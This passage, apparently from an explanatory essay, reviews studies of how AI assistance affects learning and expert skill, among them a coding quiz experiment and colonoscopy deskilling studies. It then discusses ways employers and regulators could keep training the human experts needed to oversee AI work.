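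The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% loss, and wasn't significantly faster. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The result therefore concerns anyone who learns something new with AI, not just beginners.

The quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, all of which a reviewer needs. It did not test writing code. The gap was largest for debugging, probably because developers without AI had run into more errors and learned by fixing them.

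Results also varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found six patterns.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
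| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The developers who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and learned far more. But these groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners, so telling a junior to ask more questions might not have the same effect.

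In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people who delegate learn less, but disputes the finding on speed. About half of the AI group retyped the AI's code instead of pasting it, and excluding them, the AI users were 25% faster. The assistant, GPT-4o, was also already an old model. Goedecke adds that people who learn less from each task could still learn more overall if they do more tasks. If they learned three quarters as much per task, they would need to do a third more tasks to break even, assuming each one teaches them something new.

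Other experiments also suggest that how people use AI matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI helped students during practice but lowered their later scores without it. A tutoring version designed to guide students instead of giving them answers largely avoided the loss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, and those who had used AI did worse and gave up more easily once they had to work alone.

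None of this shows what happens to a junior worker over several years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments mostly study students and novices for a short time, while workplace usage data come mostly from workers who are already skilled and don't record what they learn.

### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The best-known evidence that experts get worse after they start using AI comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4%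 after. The data covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors.

The centres didn't choose at random when doctors would have AI, so differences in patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall. The doctors may also have kept their skills but looked less carefully because they had got used to the software's help. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test, in which teams receive a checking tool in random order while researchers measure how well they work without it. If unaided performance fell further the longer a team had used the tool, patients or the time of year would be a much less likely explanation.

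*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
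|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first after adjustment for differences between patients. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but there was no clear sign that they had learned anything lasting from it. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and they gained well over a year of experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

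The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. This is reassuring for a hospital that could switch the software off, but less so for an office worker who uses AI every day and occasionally has to catch its mistakes.

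People can also lose track of their work without losing any skill. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Ways to avoid a shortage

The main remedy Catalini and colleagues propose is simulated practice. AI could generate hundreds of realistic contracts with hidden flaws, including kinds a junior lawyer might otherwise see once in ten years, and immediately tell the junior what they missed. An hour of this might teach more than an hour of real work, although the equation excludes that possibility by capping σ at one. But simulated work earns nothing, so somebody has to pay for the junior's time. Garicano suggests that competing firms could share the cost. Rayo mentions government loans or grants, and contracts in which trainees accept lower pay for some years after training, but thinks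 it may be more reasonable for universities to teach general principles that let graduates add something to AI from the start.

Overseers may also need different skills from the people who used to do the work, as Ryo did when checking the fruit-fly analysis. A future code reviewer might not need to remember how to write code. But Shen and Tamkin found a loss of skill even on a quiz that left out writing code, which is a reason for caution.

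A more radical reply is that AI will need much less oversight by the time a shortage arrives. At a loss of 3% a year, expertise would take more than 20 years to halve. By comparison, the best AI's success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41% in about one year. If one check can cover a long chain of AI work, the economy may also need far fewer overseers than it has now. The quality of the remaining experts would then matter more than their number, which would make Ide's concern about who trains them more important.

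It would be risky to count on AI becoming reliable enough to go unchecked, because somebody has to judge whether it has, and that takes expertise too. If AI stopped improving while it still made occasional serious mistakes, a profession that had stopped training people would need years to recover. But training is also a risk for students. Garicano describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill above which a person can supervise AI instead of competing with it. A student who needs five years to reach today's threshold may find that it has risen by then, so they may reasonably choose another career.

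### Employers that have changed their training

Some employers have started to design junior work so that juniors learn from it. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) describes a software workplace that gives juniors small, specific tasks chosen to help them develop. The tasks then get larger, and juniors have to define the problem themselves, consult the right senior colleagues and share what they have done. The paper also suggests judging juniors partly by how well they recognise their own mistakes and gaps in knowledge when using AI. It covers one workplace and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether these juniors will become better seniors than those trained elsewhere.

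Beginners could also practise on AI's work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a call-centre career that starts with simple calls and moves on to difficult cases, then to evaluating AI's replies, designing its conversations and supervising operations. It leaves open whether firms will invest in such careers or hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere.

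US regulators have long required licensed nuclear reactor operators to train regularly in simulators, because automated plants rarely give them a chance to practise for emergencies. Since the rule covers every plant, no owner can save money by skipping the training. But the training maintains the skills of existing operators, so a similar rule for lawyers or programmers would not by itself give firms a reason to hire beginners.
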